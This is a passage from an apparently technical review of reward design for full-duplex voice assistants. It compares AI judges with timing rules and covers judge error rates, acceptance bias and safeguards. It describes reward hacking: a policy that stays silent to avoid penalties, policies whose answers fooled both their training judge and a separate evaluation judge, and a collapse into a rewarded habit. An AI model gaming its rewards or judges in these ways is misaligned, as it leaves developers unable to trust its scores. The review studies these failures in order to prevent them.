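Δ is the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad one, and Δ₀ is the same difference in a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. Replies that score between the two thresholds don't count as good or bad, so the judge only needs to be right about the clearer cases. But a flawed reply can still be counted as good if the judge rates it highly.

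Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller judge from the same family, scored the results. The average score rose from 6.18 to 6.33, and the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. For a full-duplex model, the average rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. The researchers didn't check these gains with human raters. Judges from one family are likely to share some errors, so the true improvement could be smaller.

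Arora and colleagues also noticed that some replies had become too safe or generic to move the conversation forward. Training on emotional similarity to human speech improved the model's average rank for emotion from 2.29 to 1.98, where lower is better. Adding the judge's preferences and rewards for sound quality worsened the rank to 3.00. They suggest that the judge's preference for safe replies may have made the speech less expressive. If so, the judge changed how the assistant spoke without accepting anything that most people would call an error.

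Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) used AI feedback on a larger scale in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. They built more than 150,000 preference pairs, covering both words and timing, from recorded spoken conversations and used them to train a full-duplex model.

Recent studies more often leave timing to fixed rules. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) combined rewards for interaction with feedback on meaning in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. They report that this improved how models handle pauses, turns, backchannels and interruptions without reducing the quality of the content. *HiPLEX* uses 13 timing rewards and scores the quality of the words separately. One of its rules penalises an assistant that is still talking more than 0.16 seconds after a user interrupts.

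Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, compared rules with a learned reward. Their rule for starting a turn gives the most credit when the assistant starts at the moment a person did in the original recording:

reward = exp(−τ² / 2σ²),

where τ is how early or late the assistant starts and σ sets the tolerance, which is smaller for early starts than for late ones. Other rules cover backchannels and giving way. The alternative reward came from a neural model that estimates whether the user is speaking, pausing or finished.

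On one set of human conversations, the assistant ended its turns in time in 78.5% of cases without reinforcement learning, 93.6% with the rules and 67.6% with the neural reward. The researchers think the neural model's categories were too coarse to show whether a particular decision to start or stop was right. This neural model isn't a general-purpose judge, so the result doesn't show how one would perform. The rules are also limited because they treat one person's timing as correct when other timings might have been just as good.

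Li and colleagues used a language model judge only to evaluate the trained assistant. Gemini 3.0 Pro read timestamped transcripts and preferred the trained assistant in 20 of 26 conversations from one collection and 264 of 383 from another. To check whether the judge responded to timing at all, they shifted the assistant's speech by one second without changing the words and asked Gemini to choose between the original and shifted versions. It preferred the original in 21 of 26 cases when the shift made the assistant early and in 18 of 26 when it made the assistant late. A judge guessing at random would choose the original in at least 18 of 26 cases only about 4% of the time.

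This check is better evidence than a judge's agreement with itself. However, unlike the check, the main comparison also gave Gemini statistics about overlaps and pauses, and it always presented the trained assistant as the second candidate. A preference for the second position could therefore have inflated the result.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong goals

A policy can also learn bad behaviour from a judge that makes no mistakes, if the judge is asked the wrong question. Suppose a rule rewards an assistant for not talking over a user who interrupts. An assistant that never speaks earns full credit, even though every verdict is correct. Measuring overlap more accurately would not fix this. Tyagi and colleagues instead gave credit only if the assistant had been speaking before the interruption.

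Both problems can occur together. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge awarded points to medical answers for meeting certain criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly awarded points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it didn't grow. But when other judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without the criteria, they still preferred the original's on 78.4% of the questions. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out things that mattered.

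Developers can tell the two problems apart by asking people to apply the judge's exact criterion to a sample of the policy's replies. If people reject replies that the judge accepted, the judge is applying the criterion incorrectly. If they agree with the judge but still dislike the replies, the criterion needs to change.

### The missing experiment

Chen et al. call their judge a reward model, but they didn't use it to train a dialogue model. It was right on 77.3% of real conversations with three voice assistants. That accuracy doesn't show how it would perform as a dialogue model changed its behaviour to earn higher scores. Tyagi et al. and Arora et al. did train dialogue models with judges, but they didn't publish a TPR or TNR for those judges. It is therefore unknown how much acceptance bias a voice assistant can tolerate in training.

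A direct test would train two copies of the same assistant, one with a judge known to miss barge-ins and the other with rules that catch them. People who didn't know which copy was which would then mark the barge-ins in new conversations. If the first copy interrupted more often than it had before training, the judge's errors would have made it worse. If it interrupted about as often as before, they would only have kept it from improving.

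### Safeguards

The evidence favours rules over judges for timing. When *CharDuplex* (2026), which presents a full-duplex system that plays characters, removed two timing rules and kept only the judges' rewards, turn-taking became slightly worse and role-play didn't meaningfully improve. Rules also need protection against shortcuts, such as a check for empty replies and separate rewards for giving way and for continuing to speak. Developers should track each of these separately and stop training when one starts to fall, even if the total reward is still rising.

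More accurate judges tend to train better policies, but accuracy is only a rough guide. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it had been before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a judge with lower accuracy on a standard test trained better policies than more accurate reward models did. Combining several judges might also help, but the methods Gupta and Joshi reviewed hadn't been tested in reinforcement learning.

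Mixing in trusted verdicts can limit the harm. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers. For conversations, the trusted verdicts would have to come from people, and labelling half of all training steps would be very expensive.

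Developers also need to measure the judge's TPR and TNR on the policy's own replies at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend this because a judge's error rates can change as the replies improve. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a judge's TNR fell from 68% to 17% as it judged stronger models, presumably because their mistakes were harder to spot.

The judge that supplies the reward shouldn't be the only judge of the result. A second model is useful, as the disagreement over *SteerDuplex* shows, but it can make the same mistakes as the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to write answers that got undeserved high scores from both the judge it trained on and a separate judge the researchers had treated as the standard. People should therefore listen to a sample of the finished assistant's conversations, including ordinary ones that both judges rated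 highly.
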